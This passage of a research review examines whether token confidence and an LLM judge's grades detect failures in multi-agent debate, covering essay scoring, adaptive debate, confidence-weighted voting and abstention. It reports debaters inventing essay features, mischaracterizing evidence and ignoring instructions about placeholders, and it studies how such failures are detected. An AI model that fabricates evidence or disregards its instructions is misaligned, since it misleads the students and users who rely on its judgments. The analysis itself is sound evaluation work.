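Averaged over the two sets and the four grades, the correlation between confidence and judged quality is 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Keramati and colleagues conclude that the two signals agree for both roles, and about twice as strongly for the Constructor. *The Confident Liar* gives the Auditor's average for justification quality as 0.231, but the companion paper's figures for the two sets, 0.266 and 0.231, average 0.249. Using 0.249 raises the Auditor's overall average only to 0.181.

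The judge gave most responses the top grade of 3 points, which limits how high these correlations can be. For evidence grounding, 93.1% of responses got 3 points, compared with 79.3% for justification quality and 76.5% for instruction following. A rank correlation can't reach 1 when one measure has many tied values and the other has few. For evidence grounding, even a feature that ranked every lower-graded response below all the top-graded ones would have a correlation of only about 0.44. The Constructor's 0.336 for evidence grounding on set 8 is therefore stronger than it looks.

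The more serious problem is that only one of these four correlations is with a measure of confidence. For the Constructor on set 7, the best feature is the median log-probability of the whole response, and its positive correlation means that more confident arguments received better grades. In the other three columns, the best feature is the range of the log-probabilities of the first three tokens, which measures how uneven the opening is. A positive correlation with this range means that arguments with more uneven openings received better grades.

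That reading depends on the correlations being reported with their original signs. All the rank correlations in the companion paper's appendix are positive, so they could be absolute values. However, the appendix also reports correlations between the features and the critical-failure flag, and some of these are negative. For the Constructor on set 8, the flag's correlation is −0.287 with the range of the first three tokens and +0.285 with the median of the first five. If a flag of 1 means a failure, as in the judge's instructions, failures were less common when the range was wider and more common when opening confidence was higher.

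The other correlations are also positive. For the Constructor on set 7, the flag's correlation with the maximum of the first three tokens is +0.261. For the Auditor, its correlation with the mean of the first three is +0.194 on set 7 and +0.156 on set 8. So for both roles and both sets, the judge found critical failures more often in arguments with more confident openings.

More confident responses on set 7 still received better grades overall. Both findings can be true because a Constructor can open with a predictable phrase and then continue less predictably. But anyone who treated high opening confidence as a sign of a sound argument would favour the arguments more likely to fail. Keramati and colleagues don't discuss this reversal.

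### What the AUROC of 0.804 is made of

In the best-known result from *The Confident Liar*, confidence detected the Constructor's critical failures with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.634 for the Auditor's. The 0.804 is the average of two different features' scores, 0.849 for the maximum of the first three tokens on set 7 and 0.759 for the median of the first five on set 8. Neither feature ranked in the top three on the other set. Based on the scores of the features that did, no single feature can have averaged more than about 0.79 across the two sets, and the best may have averaged much less.

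The Auditor's average of 0.634, by contrast, comes from a single detector. The mean of the first three tokens scored 0.638 on set 7 and 0.630 on set 8, where it tied for first place. The gap between the roles may therefore be smaller than the two averages suggest if the detector is chosen in advance.

Choosing the best of many features after seeing the results also makes that feature look better than it is. The exaggeration would be small with several hundred failures in each set, but could be large with 20. Keramati and colleagues report neither the number of failures nor a margin of error for the AUROC. They also didn't choose a feature on some essays and test it on others, so we can't tell how well it would probably work on new essays.

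In the companion paper's results, a feature of the response's opening was the strongest predictor in 16 of 20 comparisons. The other four comparisons were the Constructor's four grades on set 7, where the three best features for every grade covered at least half of the response. Openings were therefore often informative but not consistently the best predictor, although the paper's abstract describes early-token confidence as consistently the strongest. *The First Tokens Matter*, apparently an earlier version of the study, likewise reports that the first few tokens consistently outperform full-response statistics.

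### What could three tokens reveal?

Keramati and colleagues explain the Constructor's higher AUROC by how it fails. It often invents features of the essay, and they argue that invented evidence contains low-probability tokens. This explanation doesn't fit the detectors that worked best. The Constructor in the horse debate had written only "As the Advocate" by its third token, so it couldn't have invented anything yet. Failures also went with higher probabilities in the opening, whereas the explanation implies lower ones.

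The opening can still contain some information about what follows. In *MADRAG*, Keramati and colleagues use the probability of a debater's first token as its confidence. They acknowledge that this token may be a neutral word such as "As", but point out that its probability depends on the entire prompt, including the essay and the trait. A weak essay might make a stock opening more likely and also lead the Constructor to exaggerate because it has little to praise. The probabilities of the first tokens would then help predict the failure, even though those tokens are not part of it.

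Differences between traits could have the same effect. The prompt names the trait, which may change the probability of each opening, and invented evidence may be more common for some traits. If arguments about conventions had both higher-probability openings and more failures, the opening's probability would seem to predict failures even if it didn't predict them among arguments about the same trait.

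The features may also reflect only which stock phrase the model chose. In the invented example above, "As the Advocate" and "The essay demonstrates" have very different ranges before either argument has begun. If the debates used the prompts in *The Confident Liar*, the opening tokens may instead have been part of a section label. Comparing responses that open with the same words and concern the same trait would test these explanations, but neither paper reports such a comparison.

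The first token means something different in a short factual answer. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) skipped punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token of the answer itself. They computed the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens at that position and converted it to a confidence score between 0 and 1. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.820 for predicting whether an answer was correct, compared with 0.793 for agreement among ten further samples grouped by meaning and 0.700 for stated confidence.

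In that experiment, the token often begins a name, so a low probability can reflect doubt between two names. Higher confidence also went with more correct answers, whereas in the essay debates more confident openings went with more critical failures. The similar averages of 0.820 and 0.804 therefore do not confirm the same effect.

### Why was the Auditor harder to assess?

Keramati and colleagues attribute the gap between the roles to different kinds of failure. The Constructor tends to overstate, by presenting weak evidence as strong or by mischaracterizing the essay. Its faults range from mild exaggeration to invention. ASAP replaces names and some other details with placeholders such as "@CAPS1", and the Auditor's failures mostly come from disobeying instructions to ignore them. It often criticizes the placeholders as though they were the student's mistakes.

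They argue that the Constructor's varied faults produce a wider spread of grades, which a confidence measure can track. The Auditor, they say, either breaks the rule or doesn't, so its grades are nearly all-or-nothing and the correlation is lower. This may explain a little of the gap, but a yes-or-no outcome allows a much higher correlation than the Auditor's. If a share *f* of the responses fails, a feature that ranks every failure below every pass has a rank correlation of √(3*f*(1 − *f*)). The Auditor's pass rate for instruction following was 84.2%, compared with 93.6% for the Constructor. For the Auditor, *f* is therefore 0.158 and the formula gives 0.63, far above the 0.170 that its best features averaged.

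The critical-failure flag is a yes-or-no outcome for both roles, yet the AUROC differs between them. So the stronger part of the explanation is that the two kinds of failure affect token probability differently. A model can discuss a placeholder as fluently as a spelling mistake, so breaking this rule may not affect the log-probabilities. Testing this would require comparing the same kind of failure in both roles, for example by measuring how well confidence detects invented evidence from the Auditor.

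The gap between the Constructor and the Auditor is also much smaller for justification quality than the overall averages suggest. With the corrected figure, confidence correlates with justification quality at 0.319 for the Constructor and 0.249 for the Auditor. Most of the difference in the averages comes from instruction following and evidence grounding. "Roughly twice as strongly" is therefore true of the average but not of justification quality.

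The Auditor's rule-breaking can change an essay's score. In *MADRAG*, Keramati and colleagues examined cases in which human raters nearly agreed and the system's score was more than one point from their average. Of the 171 errors they classified, 46 occurred mainly because the system treated placeholders as mistakes, and all 46 scores were too low. The failures that log-probabilities detect poorly can therefore be among those that matter most to the student.

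Some of the agreement between the signals may also come from judge models' preference for predictable text. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are both OpenAI models, so they may assign high probability to the same text. Neither paper compares the judge's grades with human grades.

### How many flags would be correct?

A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 5% of the Constructor's arguments contain a critical failure, and a detector catches 70% of them while also flagging 25% of the sound arguments. These rates are assumptions, but they are compatible with an AUROC of about 0.80. For 2,000 arguments, the results would be:

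| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failure | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound | 475 | 1,425 | 1,900 |
| Total | 545 | 1,455 | 2,000 |

Only 70 of the 545 flags are correct, or about 13%. The detector is still somewhat useful, because checking the flagged arguments would find 70 failures, while checking 545 arguments chosen at random would find about 27. But rejecting every flagged argument would discard nearly seven sound ones for each failure caught. If 20% of arguments contained a failure, 41% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

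The Auditor, with an AUROC of 0.634, would do much worse. If its scores for failures and for sound arguments follow bell curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 52% of sound arguments to catch 70% of failures. If 5% of arguments are failures, about 7% of its flags would be correct, barely better than the 5% expected from checking arguments at random.

These calculations treat the judge's flags as ground truth. If the judge misses a failure, the argument counts as sound, and flagging it does not count as a correct detection. Judges often miss failures when they lack the knowledge to recognize them.

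### When the signals disagree

Exceptions to the general trend may be more useful than the correlations for diagnosing a particular debate. Keramati and colleagues define three patterns of disagreement among a response's mean log-probability, the judge's total score and the final answer.

| Pattern | Mean log-probability | Judge's total | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, low quality | High | Low | Right or wrong |
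| High quality, wrong answer | High or low | High | Wrong |
| Low confidence, right answer | Low | High or low | Right |

The title *The Confident Liar* refers to high confidence paired with low judged quality, which Keramati and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of hallucination or overconfidence. For example, the Constructor might fluently praise a scene in which the student waits calmly for the horse, when the essay has no such scene. The average log-probability could be close to zero, but a judge that compares the argument with the essay should raise the flag. A judge adds most to log-probabilities in cases like this, because a check for hesitant text would accept the argument.

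Whether an argument counts as confident may depend on which part of it is measured. The definition uses the mean over the whole response. By that measure, more confident responses on set 7 generally received better grades, so confident bad arguments were exceptions. But over the first few tokens, arguments with critical failures tended to be more confident than the others. The definition also needs thresholds for "high" and "low", which Keramati and colleagues don't give.

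They attribute the second pattern, good reasoning followed by a wrong answer, to the Synthesizer failing to combine the arguments properly. The 171 errors in *MADRAG* show that this can happen. In 56 of them, the main cause was that the final scorer adopted a debater's framing without checking the essay, and in another 30 it was that the scorer accepted an unsupported claim. In one case, the scorer called an essay disjointed, although the story was in chronological order and had a clear ending.

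But a wrong answer can follow from highly graded arguments even if the Synthesizer works correctly. The Constructor must argue for strengths and the Auditor for weaknesses, and both can earn 9 points for the same essay. The judge's grades then don't indicate which side is closer to the right score. In a factual debate, the judge might give full marks to a coherent argument for a false answer, because it is instructed to ignore correctness. If the token probabilities are also high, neither signal gives any warning. This is the hardest kind of confidently wrong answer to catch, but it falls within the second pattern and has no category of its own.

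Agents can give right answers with low confidence, the opposite of a confident error, so rejecting every low-confidence argument would discard some that lead to correct answers.

Keramati and colleagues don't report how often any of the three patterns occurred. The last two patterns require comparing the signals with final answers, which neither paper does, although the human scores needed for that comparison were available for both essay sets.

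### What remains to be tested

Much of *The Confident Liar* describes planned work. The proposed tests include school word problems from GSM8K and factual questions from Natural Questions, but all the results come from essay scoring. The methods section describes running several judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, and measuring how well they agree. This comparison is easy to mistake for completed work because it is described in the present tense, but the reported grades come from a single judge model.

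The mathematics test would be particularly informative because both signals could be compared with an answer that is definitely right or wrong. In this test, the Constructor has to derive and state an answer, and the Auditor has to check each step with its own working. The test would also show whether the gap between the roles persists when the Auditor has to verify an argument rather than attack it.

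Later studies have examined some of the questions Keramati and colleagues left open. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares debaters' confidence with their correctness in debates about whether sources support a text. Confidence was a weak guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for answers at 0.9 or above. Debaters that were confident in the first round tended to stay confident in the second (a correlation of 0.69), but second-round confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness.

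Qian cites *The Confident Liar* and also combines token probabilities with an outside judge, but the judge rates agreement between debaters rather than the quality of their reasoning. In the test with secretly instructed opponents, 76.0% of replies to those opponents expressed mild disagreement, up from 25.7% in ordinary debates. However, the probability of the option the debater already held fell by only 2.5 percentage points for Qwen and 3.9 for Inkling. Qian also compared the judge's ratings with a person's, and the two agreed on 43 of 50 replies. *The Confident Liar* and its companion have no such check.

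*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) gives reason for caution about comparing several judges. Leading models often agreed strongly when they judged debates, but partly because some belonged to the same model family. Accuracy estimates based on the judges' consensus also didn't reliably match the official results. The gap was largest for the maxim of quality, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule against saying what is false or lacks evidence.

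*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) tested the link between a judge's grades and correct answers more directly, also using GPT-5-mini as the judge. The judge gave each argument up to 5 points on eight criteria, including factual grounding, logical structure and handling of counterarguments. When the debaters disagreed, the answer with the highest average score led, and it won if it also led after the next round. With three copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as the debaters, this method reached 67.2% accuracy on MMLU, the highest of the methods tested with that model.

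This suggests that grades for reasoning can help identify correct answers. But GPT-5-mini is much stronger than Phi-4-mini and may have known many of the answers, which would raise its scores for factual grounding. Bilgin and colleagues included debaters' stated confidence among the competing methods, but not their token probabilities, so their experiment doesn't complete the three-way comparison that Keramati and colleagues proposed.

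## Does acting on these signals make debates more accurate?

Bilgin and colleagues used a judge's grades to choose the winning answer after a debate. A system can also act on a signal earlier, by holding a debate only when an answer looks doubtful, or by changing which messages the debaters read and how much weight they give them. Most experiments of this kind use confidence rather than a judge's grades. The natural baseline for them is a plain vote, which needs no signal.

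### Deciding whether to debate

Debating every question uses many more tokens and often doesn't change whether the answer is correct. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared single answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash with the results of a three-agent debate. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, debate turned 11.9% of the answers from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong, and didn't change the correctness of the remaining 81.5%. It used six times as many tokens as answering once.

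iMAD tries to pick out the useful debates from a single response. The model answers with its reasoning, argues for a different answer, and then states its confidence in each side. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as counts of hedging words, and passes them with the stated confidence to a small neural network. If the network's score is below 0.7, a debate starts. Otherwise the first answer stands. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that they did not use for testing. These are the accuracies on their three text-only tests, in percent:

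| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6 | 86.8 | 71.3 | 618–764 |
| Vote among five | 77.3 | 88.2 | 74.5 | 3,482–3,772 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9 | 89.5 | 76.4 | 3,348–4,034 |
| Debate if confidence is below 0.8 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 72.6 | 812–1,161 |
| iMAD | 82.0 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 1,010–1,300 |

On MedQA and MMLU, iMAD matched the accuracy of debating every question while using about a third of the tokens. On GSM8K's word problems it was much more accurate, mainly because it skipped most of the debates that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. It also held 85% of the debates that would have corrected a wrong answer. That share fell to 60% on MedQA and about half on MMLU, so iMAD missed many of the errors that are hardest to notice. Fan and colleagues say that wrong answers to MMLU's short factual questions often sound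 fluent and confident.

The comparison may be unfair to voting. Fan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 by default, which makes a model give nearly the same response every time. If they kept that setting for the vote, five samples were little better than one.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities instead. A leading agent solves the problem, and a program finds the lowest token probability and the highest token entropy within the final answer, which avoids the dilution that comes from averaging over a long response. If either value crosses its threshold, a second agent critiques the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader still fails the confidence check, it gets hints from a third agent and then advice from a fourth. The helpers may not state an answer, and the process stops as soon as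 the leader passes the check. The later checks are probably less informative than the first because the leader's own answer is already in the context.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% in ordinary debate, 86.4% with a vote among seven samples and 87.2% with this method. The method used about 1,100 tokens per problem, and the vote used 5,200. With GPT-4.1-mini, all four approaches scored between 73.0% and 74.2%. Gemini alone scored 88.4% on GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, so its 71.3% on GSM8K in the iMAD experiment seems oddly low. The 512-token limit in that experiment may have cut some solutions short, and part of iMAD's large gain on word problems may come from repairing such failures.

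Yoa and colleagues also measured how accuracy varied with confidence across 2,000 MATH-500 answers pooled from the two models. When the lowest token probability in an answer was below 0.50, 50.9% of the answers were right. When it was at least 0.99, 85.5% were right, so about one in seven was wrong. The method never debates answers in this most confident group. Yoa and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off, arguing that helpers built on the same model would share the leader's blind spots and agree with its mistakes. That is plausible, since copies of a model often share errors, but Yoa and colleagues give no figures for debates on such answers.

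### Giving confident debaters more weight

In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, each agent's answer adds 1 to the count for that answer, and debate isn't expected to raise belief in the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's confidence instead. In an example with the same five agents, each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and three answer correctly. If the right agents have a confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.4, the new counts are 3 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 and 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.8, and belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 5.4/8.2 = 0.66. If the two confidences are swapped, the counts are 4.2 and 3.6, and belief falls to 0.54.

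Averaging over every possible number of right answers gives the expected belief after one round:

| Confidence of right agents | Confidence of wrong agents | Expected belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.655 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.602 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.543 |

The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the share of total confidence that falls on right answers. If that share tends to exceed the old belief, belief drifts upwards. But the drift is tiny when all the agents are nearly certain, as in the third row. Most of the untrained debaters that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested were nearly certain, with right agents only a few points more confident than wrong ones.

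Zhu and colleagues present a proof that expected belief in the right answer rises whenever confidence is positively related to correctness. They treat the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, and the result can fail when confidence varies a lot. Suppose right agents have a confidence of 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half, while wrong agents always have 0.49. Right agents are more confident on average, at 0.505, but expected belief in the right answer falls slightly below 0.6. Expected belief does rise if all right agents share one confidence and all wrong agents share a lower one, as in the second row.

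To make stated confidence more reliable, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, with rewards for matching it to correctness. On hard questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Agreement among repeated answers still had a higher AUROC, about 0.85 for both models. Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to revise their answers after reading their peers' answers and confidence. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six benchmarks. A "diverse start" means drawing ten opening answers and keeping five that differ as much as possible.

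| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five, no debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate, 5 rounds | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate with a diverse start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Diverse start, trained to pick the best answer | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained to use confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Diverse start, trained to use confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Confidence training beat the vote by 1.3 and 2.5 points, but the voting models were untrained, so a vote among trained copies would be a fairer comparison. The best evidence that confidence itself helps comes from comparing the two trained versions with a diverse start, where including confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

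It is also unclear how much the agents used one another's confidence. During training, they learned to ignore their peers' reasoning and confidence and write only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", but an agent can write these without being influenced by its peers.

In the paper's example debate, five copies of a model are asked which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two answer waning crescent, with confidence 2 and 3, and two answer full moon, with confidence 3 each. The fifth gives the right answer, third quarter, with confidence 2. Full moon therefore has the highest total confidence, 6, against 5 for waning crescent and 2 for third quarter. One of the copies that answered full moon then switches to third quarter and raises its confidence to 8. The exchange helped, but not by the mechanism in the proof, because the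 copy moved to the answer with the lowest total confidence.

### Choosing which messages to pass on

Nguyen and colleagues show debaters their peers' uncertainty scores, which come from log-probabilities, and the answer that won the last vote. Before each round, another model picks out the messages that disagree most with each other and with that vote, and only those go forward, unaltered. Four copies of a model debated for two rounds on six benchmarks. The average accuracies, in percent, separate the effect of the log-probabilities from the rest:

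| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among four, no debate | 49.9 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 52.9 | 54.3 | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| Debate with uncertainty scores shown | 51.5 | 54.6 | 73.3 | 69.4 |
| Debate with only the more confident half of the messages | 52.0 | 58.0 | 71.5 | 61.4 |
| Full method | 55.9 | 64.0 | 74.4 | 71.1 |

Showing the scores changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points, with an average change close to zero. Discarding the less confident half of the messages lowered accuracy for three of the four models, and Llama's fell sharply. A message with low token probability may be the only one with the right answer.

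The full method was more accurate than ordinary debate, but mostly for reasons other than its uncertainty scores. Nguyen and colleagues removed its parts one at a time in tests of the two Qwen models on arithmetic and formal logic. Ordinary debate averaged 45.6% across these tests, the full method 58.5%, and the full method without uncertainty scores 57.5%. The one-point difference between the last two is within the variation between runs. The method still scored 54.8% when it kept similar messages instead of conflicting ones, so much of the benefit seems to come from filtering messages at all, and a smaller part from keeping those that conflict.

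The full method's lead over the vote is less secure than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues report the better of the two rounds for each debate, which gives debate two chances. Their voting results also vary a lot. They reported the vote again alongside debates in which each agent reads only some of the other agents' responses. Voting involves no reading, so its accuracy should be about the same in both sets of results, but on word problems Qwen2.5-1.5B's vote scored 49.4% in one and 60.4% in the other.

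### One confidence score for the whole system

A system can combine the agents' confidence readings after the debate instead of using them to influence it. Elahi and colleagues first rescale each model's confidence to fit its accuracy on questions with known answers. If two agents disagree, the system takes the more confident one's answer and lowers the confidence. Suppose the rescaled values are Model A's 95% for Dar es Salaam and Model B's 90% for Dodoma. If exactly one of them is right and their evidence is independent, the chance that it is Model A is (0.95 × 0.10)/(0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.68. The discount for overlapping evidence, at its median strength, lowers this to 0.62. The answer is still wrong, but a user who sees a score of 0.62 has reason to check it.

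After the debate, both models give Dar es Salaam at 95%, so the discounted score would be 0.98 if the system used only those readings. The method can prevent this by ignoring Model B's switch if the rise in its confidence from 90% to 95% is too small.

The discount improves the combined score's calibration. Expected calibration error fell from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probability and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. A single debater's rescaled confidence had a lower error, around 0.03, but the combined score was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for deciding what to check.

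Much of this benefit may not require a debate. When confidence was measured by token probability, the full method had a median advantage of 0.08 points in area under the accuracy-rejection curve over combining the two models' opening confidence, a difference that could be due to chance. With stated confidence, the advantage was 0.45 points and more consistent.

Confidence was less useful for choosing between the debaters. Elahi and colleagues took the final answer of whichever debater had the higher token-based confidence. On all five tasks, the resulting F1 was within 0.3 points of the F1 from using the debater that had done better on earlier questions.

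### Comparisons at equal cost

A debate generates many responses and makes each agent read the others', so a fair comparison gives the alternative method the same budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared ordinary debate with voting at 980 matched settings. Voting did as well or better in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small budgets, where reading peers' messages leaves an agent fewer tokens for reasoning. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three rounds of debate among three small models beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote among nine independent samples, and the vote was 2.3 points ahead on common-sense questions.

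The evidence on self-correction is mixed. It outperformed debate while using fewer tokens in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, but *Think More or Read More?* reports that its accuracy falls faster than debate's as rounds accumulate. The results probably differ because Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies revise alone and then vote, while the other experiment had a single model reread its own draft. None of the methods that act on confidence has been compared with ten self-correcting copies.

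These are the comparisons with a plain vote, in percent, for the methods that do act on a signal:

| Method and test | With the signal | Plain vote | Cost relative to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMAD, MedQA | 82.0 | 77.3 | About a third of the tokens |
| Yoa and colleagues, MATH-500 | 87.2 | 86.4 | About a fifth of the tokens |
| The same, with a vote among five runs | 88.0 | 86.4 | 4% more tokens |
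| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5 | 74.3 | 25 responses instead of 5, plus training |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Falcon3-7B | 74.4 | 73.3 | At least twice as many responses |

Only the third row compares accuracy at nearly equal compute. The difference there is eight problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. The stronger argument for using confidence is that it saves compute, since Yoa and colleagues' method roughly matched a seven-sample vote with a fifth of the tokens. There is no good evidence yet that weighting or filtering messages by confidence improves accuracy more than using the same compute for more votes.

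### Why a good detector can change few answers

AUROC is calculated by comparing right and wrong answers across all questions, while voting only compares answers to the same question. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that weighting votes by confidence will improve accuracy. Suppose a model answers an easy question five times, always correctly and with 0.95 confidence. It then answers a hard question five times with 0.50 confidence, giving the same wrong answer three times and the right answer twice. Of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, confidence orders 15 correctly and ties on six, for an AUROC of 0.86. But the wrong answer still wins the vote on the hard question after weighting, because all five votes have the same weight.

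This helps explain why Althoubi found no reliable gain in 280 tests of confidence-weighted voting. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction and trains a model to be more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. Confidence-weighted voting beat majority voting by 1.5 percentage points for that model, compared with differences of +0.4 and −0.8 points for models trained in two other ways.

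A detector can also find an error that debate can't fix. On MedQA, Gemini's single answers were wrong 23.4% of the time, and debate would have corrected about half of these. A perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, would send all the wrong answers and none of the right ones to debate, which would bring accuracy to 88.5%. iMAD and debating every question both reached about 82%.

In Yoa and colleagues' own tests, doubling the number of debates improved accuracy only slightly. With GPT-4.1-mini on MATH-500, they raised the probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, which increased the share of problems sent for help from 21.4% to 42.8%. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.1%, a net gain of five right answers from about 107 more debates. They report that the leader sometimes accepted a valid criticism but couldn't work out the correct solution.

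Debate can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tested whether the answers in a three-sample vote could predict where debate would help. These answers could identify questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful. Debate's wins and losses against voting largely cancelled out.

### When to abstain or check

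If debate is unlikely to fix a doubtful answer, the system can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs as well as the confidence. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, a reliable check is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* > *k*, where *L* is the cost of a mistake and *k* is the cost of the check. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a check, any answer with less than a 95% chance of being right should be checked. The rule needs calibrated confidence, because answers that score 0.99 but are right only 85% of the time would go unchecked when they should be checked.

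*From Debate to Decision* (2026) builds such a rule from the probabilities that debaters state for each possible answer. It averages these across the debaters, then uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off so that the options above it include the right answer about 95% of the time, a technique called conformal prediction. If only one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it refers the question and the remaining options to a person. In the Tanzania debate, the opening averages might be 0.525 for Dar es Salaam and 0.475 for Dodoma, so both would remain and a person would decide. After Model B switches to Dar es Salaam, that might be the only option left, and the system would act on it.

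On MMLU-Pro, 81.9% of the debates that ended in a wrong consensus still had more than one option in the set, so the rule would have stopped them. When the set shrank to one option before the last round, 90.0% to 96.8% of the answers were right. The paper attributes this to selection rather than better reasoning, since the harder questions, including most of the law questions, went to people. A simple confidence threshold can catch as many wrong answers, but it doesn't give the person a short list of options. The 95% guarantee applies only if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, not if the debate stops as soon as one option remains.

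When an agent has to take several steps, agreement between runs seems more useful for deciding when to abstain than for choosing an answer by vote. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because an early wrong action tended to lead every run to the same wrong result. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about four in ten questions unanswered. That may be worthwhile when the action is hard to undo. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that the reason to stop may appear only after an agent has begun using its tools, so a confidence check on the first answer can come too early.

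Debaters' disagreements also show what to check. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that finds where the agents' reasoning diverges and examines the evidence at that point. On school word problems where only a minority was right, it recovered the right answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 34.7% for a model that solved the problem from scratch. When the majority was right, the method kept its answer in 97.3% of cases. Even that small loss matters, because right majorities are much more common. If 90 of 100 problems have a right majority and five have only a right minority, the method would lose about 2.4 right answers and gain about 3.3.

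Examining the reasoning works for a word problem because the text contains everything needed to find the mistake. It can't supply a missing fact, such as the definitions in Wu and Xiao's experiment. When agents disagree about whether Dar es Salaam or Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania, looking it up takes less work than another round of debate and is much more likely to settle the question.
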